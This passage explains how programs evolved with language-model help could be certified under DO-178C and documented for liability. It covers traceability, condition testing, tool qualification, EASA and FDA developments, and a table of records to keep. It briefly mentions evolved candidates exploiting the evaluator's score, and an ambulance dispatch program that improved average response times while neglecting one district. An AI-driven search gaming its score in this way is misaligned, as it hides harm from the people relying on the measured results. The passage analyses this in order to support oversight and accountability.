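Liability law mostly applies after an accident, while certification requires evidence before anyone uses the software. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, is a demanding example. It doesn't apply to ambulance dispatch, but someone who evolved a program for an aircraft would probably have to satisfy it.

The standard sets five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. At the more critical levels, developers write high-level software requirements based on what the aircraft system needs, turn these into detailed requirements and then write code. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code and each piece of code to a requirement.

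Testing follows the same links. Developers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the code sends an ambulance if it is free and less than eight minutes away. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. Code that no test reaches may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

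Evolution reverses this order, producing the code before anyone has written detailed requirements for it. A developer could write requirements to match the winning program, but tests based on them would only confirm that the code does what it already does. If the dispatch developer made "park idle ambulances near the busiest districts" a requirement, the program would pass, and Harbour would still wait for ambulances.

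Short programs are easier to justify. For Google's scheduling rule, an engineer could start with the purpose of using processor time and memory evenly, write a requirement for that, and show how each part of the formula meets it. A number such as the 61 in Forsyth's heart rule is harder to justify, because it comes from the data rather than from any stated need. Evolved programs could contain dozens of such numbers. DO-178C allows requirements that don't trace to a higher one, but developers have to pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Evolved programs can also contain useless code, which developers would have to remove or justify.

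If a tool writes code for an aircraft and could introduce an error, its developers must show that the tool is reliable, unless people fully check its output. A language model that gives different answers to the same prompt is a poor candidate for approval, so the practical choice is to check the evolved code as strictly as if a person had written it. The tests that guided the search are weak evidence that the code is correct, because the program was selected for passing them.

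Regulators have recently concentrated on trained models. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, covering systems that learn from data. An evolved program with no trained model may not fit that description. If so, the ordinary software rules would still apply in full. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends reporting how well a device works for different groups of patients. A similar breakdown by district would have exposed the Harbour problem.

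### Records to keep

A court or certifier will want to know what people knew and when. Repeating a search rarely produces the same program, so the company has to save this evidence during the original run.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Every version of the evaluator, with its test data and the reason for each change | What the score measured when it selected the program |
| The seed program, random seeds and settings | How the search started, and which parts can be repeated |
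| The exact language models, prompts and responses | Where an edit came from, and whether a person suggested it |
| The lineage: each ancestor of the final program, with its edits and scores | When the harmful behaviour first appeared |
| Rejected exploits, with the check added after each one | Which dangers the developers already knew about |
| Tests outside the search, and results after release | Whether anyone looked for harm that the score didn't measure |
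| The sign-off, with names, dates and the evidence each person saw | Who decided to release the program, and on what basis |

Matheson advises companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act. For the dispatch program, someone at the ambulance service should have had the job of checking response times and the authority to switch back to the old program.

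A company selling in the EU should keep these records for at least ten years after the product reaches the market, because injured people generally have that long to bring a claim. They have 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, and a substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period.

The log of rejected exploits can hurt the company as well as help it. If the developer had once rejected a candidate for neglecting a small district, the family could use that entry to prove that the danger was foreseeable. But if the company refused to hand over the log, the court could presume a defect, and without the log the next developer might make the same mistake.

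The sign-off should also list what nobody tested. For the dispatch program, it would have read: "The program reduced the average response time from 9 to 8.35 minutes. We did not measure response times by district." The medical director would then have had to ask for the missing figures or sign without them.
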